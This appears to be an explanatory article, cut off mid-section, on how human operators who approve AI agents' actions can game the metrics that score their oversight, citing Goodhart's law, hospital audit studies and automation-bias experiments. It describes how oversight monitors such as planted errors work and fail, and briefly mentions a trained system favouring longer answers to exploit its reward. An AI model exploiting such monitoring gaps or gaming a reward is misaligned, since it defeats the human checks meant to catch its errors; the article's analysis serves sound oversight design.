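# How human overseers game the metrics that score their oversight

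## What is scored when human oversight is scored

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having a person, called the operator or overseer, check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to approve, change or stop it. A common case involves an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without instructions for each one. Suppose an agent in a company's finance department matches invoices to orders and prepares the payments. Before each payment leaves the account, the operator gets a prompt to approve or reject it. At the end of the week, the log shows 600 prompts, 596 approvals and four rejections. The company wants to know whether the operator is really checking, but it can't tell from the log. The agent may have made only four mistakes, or the operator may have stopped reading on Tuesday and rejected four payments because the amounts looked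 odd.

Researchers have proposed scoring the operator by timing reviews, counting rejections, and planting false invoices to see whether the operator notices. Operators who know about the score can raise it by letting a prompt sit for a minute before approving it, or by rejecting a few harmless payments each day. This is gaming, which means raising a number by methods that the operator knows, or could easily know, do not improve the checking. Schools and police forces have long experience of it. Direct evidence about people who oversee AI is still scarce because the proposals to score them are new.

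### Real oversight, indicators and composite scores

Real oversight means catching and correcting harmful errors that would otherwise have gone through, while stopping few sound outputs by mistake. This definition excludes some things that a manager might count. If an operator rejects a payment that the bank's fraud filter would have blocked anyway, the rejection prevented nothing. An operator who notices a wrong account number but approves the payment because there is no time to query it hasn't corrected the error. An operator who rejects every payment will stop all the bad ones, but will also leave suppliers unpaid.

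*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also judges the effectiveness of oversight by its results, namely how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. In the most demanding form it describes, called synergy, the overseer intervenes on erroneous outputs and trusts sound ones, so that oversight also limits the risks that human intervention introduces.

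Nobody can read real oversight off a log. To do so, the company would have to know which of the 600 payments were wrong, and a company that knew would hardly need the operator. It falls back instead on oversight indicators, each of them one recorded quantity that it takes as a sign of real oversight, such as the time spent on a review. A composite score is a single number that the company makes by weighting several indicators and adding them up:

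S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is an indicator converted to a common scale, say from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In an invented example, the weights are 0.2 for review time, 0.3 for override rate (the share of outputs that the operator rejects or changes) and 0.5 for planted errors caught. An operator with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 on the three scales gets 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.71. That score depends on two choices about how to convert seconds or percentages to the common scale and how much each indicator should count.

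### What a record of clicks leaves out

A company that defines effective oversight by its results still needs to know what has to be true of the operator for good results to follow. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account: a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the setting.

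Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The payment log holds some evidence of it, since a rejection followed by a payment that never left the bank proves that the reject button works. But Sterz and colleagues warn of pseudo-options, controls that only seem to change anything, and a click on one of these looks the same in the log as any other click. Overseers can also have formal authority that they cannot freely use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers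 discouraged or forbade overrides. A low override rate in such an office is evidence about the managers, but hardly any about the advisers' judgement.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. A log can show that the operator kept an invoice open for 40 seconds, but not whether the operator understood it. Nor can it show self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which includes keeping one's attention on the job, because an operator who daydreams in front of the invoice can record the same 40 seconds. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming.

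Fitting intentions leave the least evidence. To have them, an operator must want to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone else the system affects. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who overwrite outputs to feel needed, and others who let a doubtful output pass because an override would oblige them to file a report they could not defend. The log records the first as an override and the second as an approval, so a manager who reads it will mistake them for vigilance and agreement. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to claim back benefits between 2016 and 2019, had the same problem on a large scale. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding, at least in theory, to stop wrong debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

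Robodebt's targets counted output. A score for checking may instead encourage careful oversight, but Sterz and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder effective oversight, from training to time pressure, and ask which of the four conditions each one affects. Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, is the only factor they mark as both helping and hindering the same condition, fitting intentions. People who expect to answer for their work may try harder, or they may choose whatever is easiest to defend. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding, but it is a reason not to assume that scoring overseers leaves their behavior unchanged.

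### Why organisations want a measure

Part of the pressure is legal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Sterz and colleagues read the demand for effectiveness as a minimum threshold, but the law prescribes no score and gives no number for that threshold. Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed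 areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The other part of the pressure comes from evidence that people accept wrong advice from machines. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which a person relies on the system's output instead of looking at the facts. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, accuracy fell when a wrong machine recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.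 Neither experiment studied operators who approve an agent's actions all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" in that situation, in which users stop paying close attention to the prompts they approve, though some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts of their work. A reliable system makes the problem worse because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to turn to other tasks when the machine is nearly always right.

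A company cannot learn from the law or the psychology how well its own operators are doing. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Employers largely control the context, including the length of the queue, the hours and what happens to someone who says no. The EDPS wants regular external audits that examine, among other things, how far operators rely on the system uncritically. It points to an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, where police officers followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS cautions that this figure may reflect a good tool as well as passive officers. It also recommends awareness checkpoints, which are short tasks or simulated anomalies that interrupt the routine and yield data on the operator's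 attention. The EDPS document is guidance and offers no legal interpretation, but the audits and checkpoints it recommends are already ways of measuring the operator.

### The indicators proposed in 2026

Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose measuring the quality of oversight from the operator's behaviour during the work, a method they call behavioural monitoring. Their position paper argues for the method but does not test it. The table lists the five indicators that concern the operator.

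| Indicator | How the organisation records it |
|---|---|
| Review time | The software logs the interval between the prompt and the operator's answer, and the organisation looks for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay level, or that take no longer when the agent's actions grow more complex. |
| Override rate | The software counts the outputs that the operator rejects or changes, and the organisation follows the share over time and against the complexity of the work. |
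| Requests for evidence | The software logs each occasion on which the operator asks for more information, and the organisation checks whether requests rise with what is at risk. |
| Planted errors caught | Someone puts known mistakes, also called canaries or seeded faults, into the agent's output, and the organisation counts how many the operator flags. |
| Later audits | Reviewers go back over past decisions and judge whether the operator decided well. |

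Most of these measures describe a pattern rather than a level. Mitchell and colleagues look for a change that suggests flagging attention, and do not propose that 40 seconds is a good review or that five per cent is a healthy override rate. They would use a missed canary to trigger a break, a rotation to other work, or retraining. An operator has little to fear from a measure used this way, but would feel differently about the same data in an annual appraisal.

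*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a more formal scheme from software security. It lists seven conditions for competent human review in pipelines where AI models write code, defend it and attack it to find flaws, and gives an indicator for each. Several indicators overlap with those in the table, but Ghanem uses more specific reference points. He compares the median review time with the time available for the decision, and the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, reasoning that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. He also measures competence separately from vigilance. A periodic test without AI help shows whether the reviewer can find seeded faults, while the catch rate over time shows whether the reviewer still does so on the job.

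Two further indicators in Ghanem's list require a change in the work itself. For one, the reviewer writes down a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, and the organisation records how often this happens and how often the two disagree. For the other, staff run drills and time how long it takes to halt the system. Ghanem also requires reviewers to be organisationally separate from the team that builds or operates the models, as shown by a chart of reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest. Reviewers cannot improve this separation through their own effort, but they can affect the catch rates, the override rate and the review time. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Ghanem offers the indicators as a design and reports no trial in which people worked under them.

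At least one framework, COHESION, already combines such things into a single score. It rates oversight continuously on seven weighted dimensions, giving a result from 0 to 1,000 and a signed file of evidence. The criteria include escalations that fire, reviewers with the authority and competence to act, override paths that people use, and a record that an auditor can verify. The case for COHESION rests on "judgment decay", a gradual fall in how often reviewers exercise independent judgement. A graph shows this rate falling below an "Article 14 floor" of 60 per cent in the ninth month and reaching 22 per cent after eighteen months, but the graph is labelled "illustrative" and Article 14 contains no such floor. COHESION also uses the superseded date of August 2026 and cites fines of up to 35 million euros or seven per cent of turnover, which Legal 500 associates with the Act's prohibited practices.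 It presents no evidence that organisations with higher scores let fewer errors through. For now it is an untested proposal, useful mainly as an example of the form that such scores are likely to take.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Mitchell and colleagues give two warnings about behavioural monitoring. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. They leave open how best to apply the methods given these problems. They also recommend that organisations reward high-quality oversight and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. This is sensible advice, but organisations would need a way to tell high-quality oversight from low, and the monitoring data would be the obvious thing to use. An organisation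 that adopted both the monitoring and the rewards could easily end up rewarding overseers for their monitoring results, which would give them a reason to game those results.

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the 1960s, British data seemed to show a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and officials hoped to use it to control the growth of money. The relation broke down after a banking reform in 1971. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart concluded that a regular pattern in the statistics tends to break down once officials lean on it to control the economy.

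The best-known version of Goodhart's law is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's idea from central banking to the measurement of people. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

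Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently reached a similar view, which he published in 1976. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the activity that it was supposed to track. One of his examples was the school achievement test. Under normal teaching, test scores may be a fair guide to what pupils know, but once they become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and damage the teaching too.

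People often treat the three as one law, but they make different claims. Suppose the finance department's old logs show that operators who spent at least a minute on each payment caught more errors, so the company makes one minute the standard. Goodhart's sentence is about the link between review time and errors caught. That link held before review time became a target, but it may fail once operators learn to wait out the minute, even if they check exactly as well as before. Strathern's wording is about the measure itself, which no longer separates careful operators from careless ones when everyone takes 61 seconds. Campbell adds that the work can suffer. Operators who watch the clock pay less attention to the invoice, so more bad payments may go through. A company could tolerate a worthless indicator if it knew the indicator was worthless. Campbell's claim is more serious for oversight because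 it describes a case where the scoring itself lets errors through.

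## How people change when they know they are measured

Scoring can affect operators in other ways besides making them watch the clock. An operator who learns that the company will start planting false invoices may read every invoice to the end for the first time in months. Reactivity is social scientists' term for any change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is observed or measured. It can be good or bad for the work, and a company cannot tell which from a rise in scores alone.

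### Five responses to a score

The table sets out five ways in which the operator who approves an agent's payments might respond. All of them can raise the score.

| Response | What the operator does | What happens to real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | After missing a planted error, the operator starts to compare account numbers with the supplier file, and keeps doing so when the scoring ends. | It rises and stays up. |
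| Improvement while watched | The operator compares account numbers in the weeks when an auditor reviews decisions, and skips the comparison in other weeks. | It rises, then falls back. |
| Shifted effort | The operator notices that the planted errors are always wrong amounts, studies the amounts and stops looking at account numbers. | It rises for one kind of error and falls for another. |
| Changed record | The operator lets each prompt sit for a minute before approving it, or rejects a few harmless payments. | It stays the same or gets worse. |
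| Cheating | The operator gets a list of the planted invoices from a colleague, or runs a script that imitates a review. | It stays the same or gets worse. |

Cheating breaks a rule, so it is easier to punish than merely changing the record, which may not break any. A company can threaten to dismiss anyone who passes round the list of planted invoices, but it can hardly discipline someone for taking a minute over a payment when a minute is the standard. One person may also respond in several ways at once, for instance by learning a useful check from the planted errors and also padding the review times.

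### Where gaming begins

A response counts as gaming only if the operator could easily know that it does not improve real oversight. This criterion excludes lasting improvement and covers nearly all cheating, but the cases in between need more careful judgment.

Suppose an operator who used to approve payments in ten seconds starts taking a minute, only because the company scores review time. To fill the time she reads the invoice, and she catches twice as many errors as before. She isn't gaming the metric, even though she slowed down for the score, because her method improves oversight and so she can't know that it fails to. The definition of gaming depends on the method and on what the operator can know about it, not on her motive. A company has no record of motives, and it has little reason to care about them if its operators are catching the errors.

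Her colleague also takes a minute over each invoice, but he spends it reading the news. One afternoon he glances up and happens to notice a misspelt supplier's name. That doesn't change the verdict on his method, which depends on how it performs over many invoices. Over a year, he would probably catch about as many errors this way as with ten-second approvals, and he could easily work that out.

A third operator waits out the minute in good faith, because her trainer taught her that this is how to check carefully. Whether she is gaming depends on what she can easily find out. If the company sends her a weekly list of errors she missed, and the list is as long as ever, she can see that waiting doesn't help, and she is gaming if she carries on. If she never hears what became of the payments, she is mistaken rather than gaming. Her score is still as inflated as that of the man with the newspaper,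 so a company that has ruled out gaming doesn't yet know whether the score is right.

Managers can cause gaming too. If a manager who dislikes explaining low override rates to head office tells the team to reject three payments in every hundred, the operators who comply are gaming the indicator, but the manager is mostly to blame.

Shifted effort is not always gaming. If a company plants wrong amounts because they cause its largest losses, an operator who concentrates on them is doing what the company wants. But the company might plant them because they are easy to invent. An operator who then neglects false account numbers, knowing that they cost the company more, is raising the score by doing the job worse. The next section models this tradeoff.

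Overseers who check more carefully while they are watched are not gaming the metric under this definition, because the extra checking improves their oversight for as long as it lasts. The score for an audited week is accurate for that week. It is misleading only when someone uses it to estimate performance over the rest of the year, and much of the evidence on reactivity concerns that mistake.

### The Hawthorne records

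The most famous evidence of reactivity is among the weakest. In 1924 the National Research Council, an American scientific body, began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago to find out whether better lighting raised the output of women who assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. According to the story that later appeared in textbooks, their output rose every time the engineers changed the lighting, even when the room became darker. The attention had supposedly made them work harder, and "Hawthorne effect" became the popular name for reactivity.

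Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts thought they no longer existed. The economists Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in two archives, in Milwaukee and Boston. Staff had altered the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output jumped on Mondays whether or not the lights had changed, because Saturday output was always very low. After Levitt and List adjusted for the day of the week, the weather, holidays and other influences, a change of lighting had no statistically significant effect on output that day or the next.

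Levitt and List also looked for a slower effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were in progress than before they began. Most of this result came from comparing one room, where the experiments continued, with two rooms where they had stopped. The result disappeared when Levitt and List added finer controls for the time and the room, and they leave open whether the experiments or something else caused the gain. The women knew that the experimenters controlled the lamps but not the daylight, and their output followed changes in the lamps somewhat more closely. This is another hint that they were responding to the experiments, but a typical change in artificial light moved output by less than one per cent.

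In their 2011 published version, Levitt and List call the traditional descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", while allowing for subtler effects. Izawa (2011) objects that they glossed over critical details of the lighting experiments, so the dispute is not quite settled. Still, the Hawthorne experiments offer little support for the idea that people reliably work harder when someone studies them. They offer even less evidence about gaming, because the experimenters counted finished relays and coils, and it is hard to raise that count without making more of them.

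### Hand-washing in sight of an auditor

Hospitals offer better evidence, because electronic sensors can record what staff do when no inspector is present. Many hospitals send auditors onto the wards to see how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) used a system that recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub and tracked the auditors' locations in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months. Dispensers within an auditor's sight were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that they had just arrived at busy moments.

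The extra washing took place in the hallways, where the auditors could see it, and the rate inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. Srigley and colleagues counted dispenser uses without knowing how many of them the hygiene rules called for. Some staff may have remembered a duty they usually forgot, which would be an improvement while they were watched. Others may have cleaned their hands for show, which would change only the record. A count of dispenser uses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

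*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study of how often staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands when they should have. In the second phase, human observers recorded compliance on 64.7 per cent of occasions, and an electronic system running at the same time recorded 70.6 per cent. When no human observer was present, the electronic system recorded compliance on 40.3 per cent of 26,421 occasions. A sensor fault is unlikely to explain a drop of that size, because the two methods roughly agreed when they ran together. The comparison is imperfect, though. Only two rooms had the equipment, and it ran day and night, so staff may have been doing different work during the unobserved hours.

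The gap varies widely between studies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* summarises earlier research that compared open with secret observers. Before 2009, open observers recorded compliance 7 to 16 percentage points higher. After a new standard that year set out five moments for hand hygiene, the difference was 30 to 34 points. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, many opportunities to observe the behaviour, low initial compliance and a rule that is easy to follow all influence the effect. Operators approving an agent's payments can be observed often, since they answer hundreds of prompts a week, and waiting a minute before each click is easy. The company is trying to find out whether they start from a low level of care.

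The effect of being observed can also fade quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared electronic records with human audits and found that the effect was short-lived on inpatient wards and varied with the time and the auditor's location. Staff learn to recognise the auditors. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, one infection-control specialist described a nurse who got up from the nurses' station and warned colleagues in the intensive care unit, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Some hospitals recruited students as auditors, but staff identified them after about a month.

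These findings apply only partly to AI oversight. The software that logs approvals runs all day, so an operator cannot wait for it to leave, as hospital staff could with an observer on the ward. But the software records only some of the work. Review times and clicks are visible, like the hallway dispensers, while checking an invoice against the supplier file may leave no trace. An operator who behaves as the hospital staff did would take more care over the work that is recorded.

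### Hospitals in inspection week

A hospital could improve hand hygiene in front of an auditor without making any patient safer. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, looked at deaths instead. American hospitals are accredited through unannounced inspections by The Joint Commission. The researchers compared deaths among Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an inspection with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and after it, using admissions from 2008 to 2012.

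Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). When the researchers reassigned the inspection dates at random a thousand times, the real decrease was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes. Mortality fell further in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The overall adjusted gap is small, but if the inspections caused it, there were roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks.

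The number of patients alive a month later is harder for a hospital to fake than its paperwork, so the study is better evidence than any hand-washing audit that observation can improve the work itself. The improvement was temporary, since mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. The number of admissions, length of stay and procedures were similar. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the effect to traffic slowing down near a police car, and Jena suggests that fewer distractions and closer attention could help patients. The study's other outcomes, including *C. difficile* infections and two standard indicators of patient safety, showed no significant change. Some of these events are rare, so the study may have missed a small improvement. But a hospital judged only by those indicators would have looked no better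 during the weeks when fewer of its patients died. A company that scores overseers could likewise overlook a real improvement that doesn't show up in its indicators.

There is some evidence that accreditation also has lasting benefits. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five found none, and no study concluded that the overall effect was negative. Several of the positive findings come from comparing hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards to hospitals that did not. Well-run hospitals may be better at both compliance and medicine, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than a comparison of the same hospital from one week to the next.

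### When the score becomes the goal

An operator can also inflate a score without meaning to deceive anyone. Accounting researchers use the word surrogation for the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012) and ran two experiments on how pay affects the tendency. Managers surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a company's strategy than when it depended on several.

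They explain this by attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. An operator would find it hard to judge whether she had checked an invoice well, but she can easily tell whether she spent a minute on it. Self-interest does not fully explain surrogation, because it persisted in the experiments when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that pursuing the measure cost people money.

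People do not need a bonus to fall into surrogation, either. *Surrogation*, a later study of the roles of measurement and cognitive effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it, and supports the idea that resisting surrogation takes more mental effort than giving in to it. A company that heeds the warning from Mitchell and colleagues and keeps monitoring data out of performance evaluation removes one reason to game the numbers, but this evidence suggests that operators may still confuse the numbers with good checking.

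Gaming may turn into surrogation. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that when people earned money for a single measure, they first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to see it as more closely tied to the outcome than they had before. They may have done so to escape the discomfort of acting against their own judgement. An operator who starts waiting a minute as a trick could come to believe, after some months, that the wait helps. A manager who then asked about it would get a sincere answer that didn't reveal it began as a trick.

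Two remedies have some experimental support. Bentley found less distortion and less surrogation when people could explain their decisions in writing. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy behind the measures. Taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice did not have the same effect. A company could likewise let its operators help decide which errors matter most before telling them how it will count those errors.

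All of these experiments concerned business decisions, and none tested overseers of AI. The finding about pay is also hard to apply to a composite score. Because the score combines several indicators, the operator should be less likely to mistake any one of them for oversight. But the operator sees, and is perhaps paid for, a single number at the end of the month, and may mistake that number for oversight instead.

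### Accountability and automation errors

The best argument for scoring overseers is that people who use automated systems make many errors when nobody holds them to account. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

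The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, whereas students without it missed 0.18. Failing to notice a problem because the machine hasn't pointed it out is called an omission error, and following a machine's instruction when other evidence contradicts it is called a commission error. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students obeyed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student obeyed none of the six. The students did not trust the aid blindly, since they guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They also did better with it overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for the students without it. But they were poor at catching its mistakes, which is the task of an operator who approves an agent's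 actions.

Practice alone doesn't seem to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experimental research, found it among experts as well as novices, chiefly when other tasks competed for their attention. Similar effects appear with newer AI tools. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. Operators who score well in their first weeks with a system may therefore need checking again once they are used to it.

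Accountability can reduce these errors, but Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that its effect depended on what people were accountable for. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Neither experiment involved a long working week or a score that affected anyone's pay, so the participants had little time or incentive to learn how to game a score.

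The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in highly automated cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance. The added accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for both students and commercial pilots.

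This has at least two possible explanations. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or the feeling may matter, but an experimenter's instructions may add little to the accountability a professional already feels. Either way, a company shouldn't expect that announcing a new score will produce the attitude of the careful pilots. The second explanation leaves more hope for operators who click through payment prompts, since many of them may start with a weaker sense of responsibility than an airline pilot.

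Sterz and colleagues suspected that accountability could either strengthen or weaken an overseer's intentions, and research on other kinds of decisions gives some support to both. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability in a managerial setting, accountable people paid close attention to the research they were given, and relied more on their own judgement when it was not very informative about the problem. They also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often put in more effort and decide better, but that trying to anticipate what someone else wants can lead to worse decisions. For example, an operator whose manager hates late payments might start approving doubtful invoices and feel confident about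 those approvals.

The choice of what to hold operators accountable for therefore matters a good deal. Accuracy and overall performance are close to real oversight, and accountability for them reduced errors in the laboratory. Review time is much less closely related to real oversight, so these experiments don't support a score based on seconds and clicks.

### Electronic monitoring at work

A company will use software to collect most of the data it can record about its operators. Researchers call this electronic performance monitoring and have studied it in many kinds of job. The largest body of evidence comes from Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022), whose meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covered 94 independent samples totaling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers were under more stress.

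By contrast, an older meta-analysis (Carroll, 2006) found that more electronic monitoring went with better performance. Carroll treated monitoring as a way of giving workers feedback, which may explain some of the difference, since people can learn from a list of their mistakes in a way they can't from a camera. The later and broader result deserves more weight in judging what monitoring does on average.

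An average effect of zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Some workers may have improved because they learned from the data, while others got worse because they neglected whatever the software didn't measure. The research also wasn't mainly about people who check machines, so it doesn't prove that monitoring overseers of AI would fail. But given these results, anyone who claims that logging overseers' behaviour will by itself make them more careful needs to provide evidence.

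*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an earlier version of the work by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored them openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. On this evidence, a company that logs its operators' every click without telling them why has little reason to expect better checking along with the added stress.

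## Why a composite score can rise while oversight gets worse

A score can stop reflecting the quality of the work even when no one is deceiving the company. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, three of which can happen even if the operators don't know that anyone is measuring them.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Suppose 50 operators each face 20 planted invoices in a month, and each operator has a 60 per cent chance of catching each invoice. There is a better than even chance that at least one operator will catch 17 or more. A company that promotes this person will expect a catch rate of 85 per cent and get 60. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for luck. Real operators do differ in skill,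 so the top scorer is probably better than average, but by less than the score suggests. Only an exact measure avoids the effect, but a company can allow for it. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, the company should expect an operator who scores 20 points above average to be about 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat because it can be allowed for.

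Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict. Suppose the AI agent gets three payments in every hundred wrong. In the old logs, operators reject between one and three per cent of payments, and the stricter ones catch more errors. The company concludes that stricter review is better and brings in a reviewer from another department who rejects 30 per cent. At least 27 of every 30 rejections now block a correct payment. The link between rejections and errors caught was real, but it held only in the range the company had observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Readings from calmer days would not reveal the problem.

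Causal Goodhart comes from the company's own intervention. In the case of the one-minute standard, longer reviews had tended to catch more errors because careful reading takes time. If the company now keeps the approve button grey for a minute, every review lasts at least that long, but nobody reads more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical case from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a system that learns to favour length will pick longer answers that are no better.

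Only the adversarial variant needs an operator who knows, or guesses, what the company measures. The operator who rejects a few harmless payments each day is an example. Sometimes the operator already wanted something else, such as an easy afternoon, and uses a good score to hide it. In other cases the reward creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, an operator paid a bonus for every error caught has a reason not to report a known fault in the AI agent, because the fault keeps producing errors to catch.

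*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints are reasonable, but it is still useful for a company that scores overseers to distinguish the adversarial variant from the others. Hiding the scoring rule may hinder an operator who wants to game it, but it does nothing about a lucky top scorer or a greyed-out button. If a company's scores stop predicting its losses, that alone doesn't show that anyone has gamed them.

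### How a reward moves attention

The four variants explain how a score can lose its meaning. The checking itself might also get worse because of what an operator gives up to raise the score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard economic model of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test results, which opponents feared would crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

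In the simplest form of the model, an operator divides attention between understanding each invoice, which the company can't measure, and producing whatever the software records. The burden on the operator depends only on the total attention given to both tasks. The model also assumes that people will work up to some limit without any special reward, and may enjoy it.

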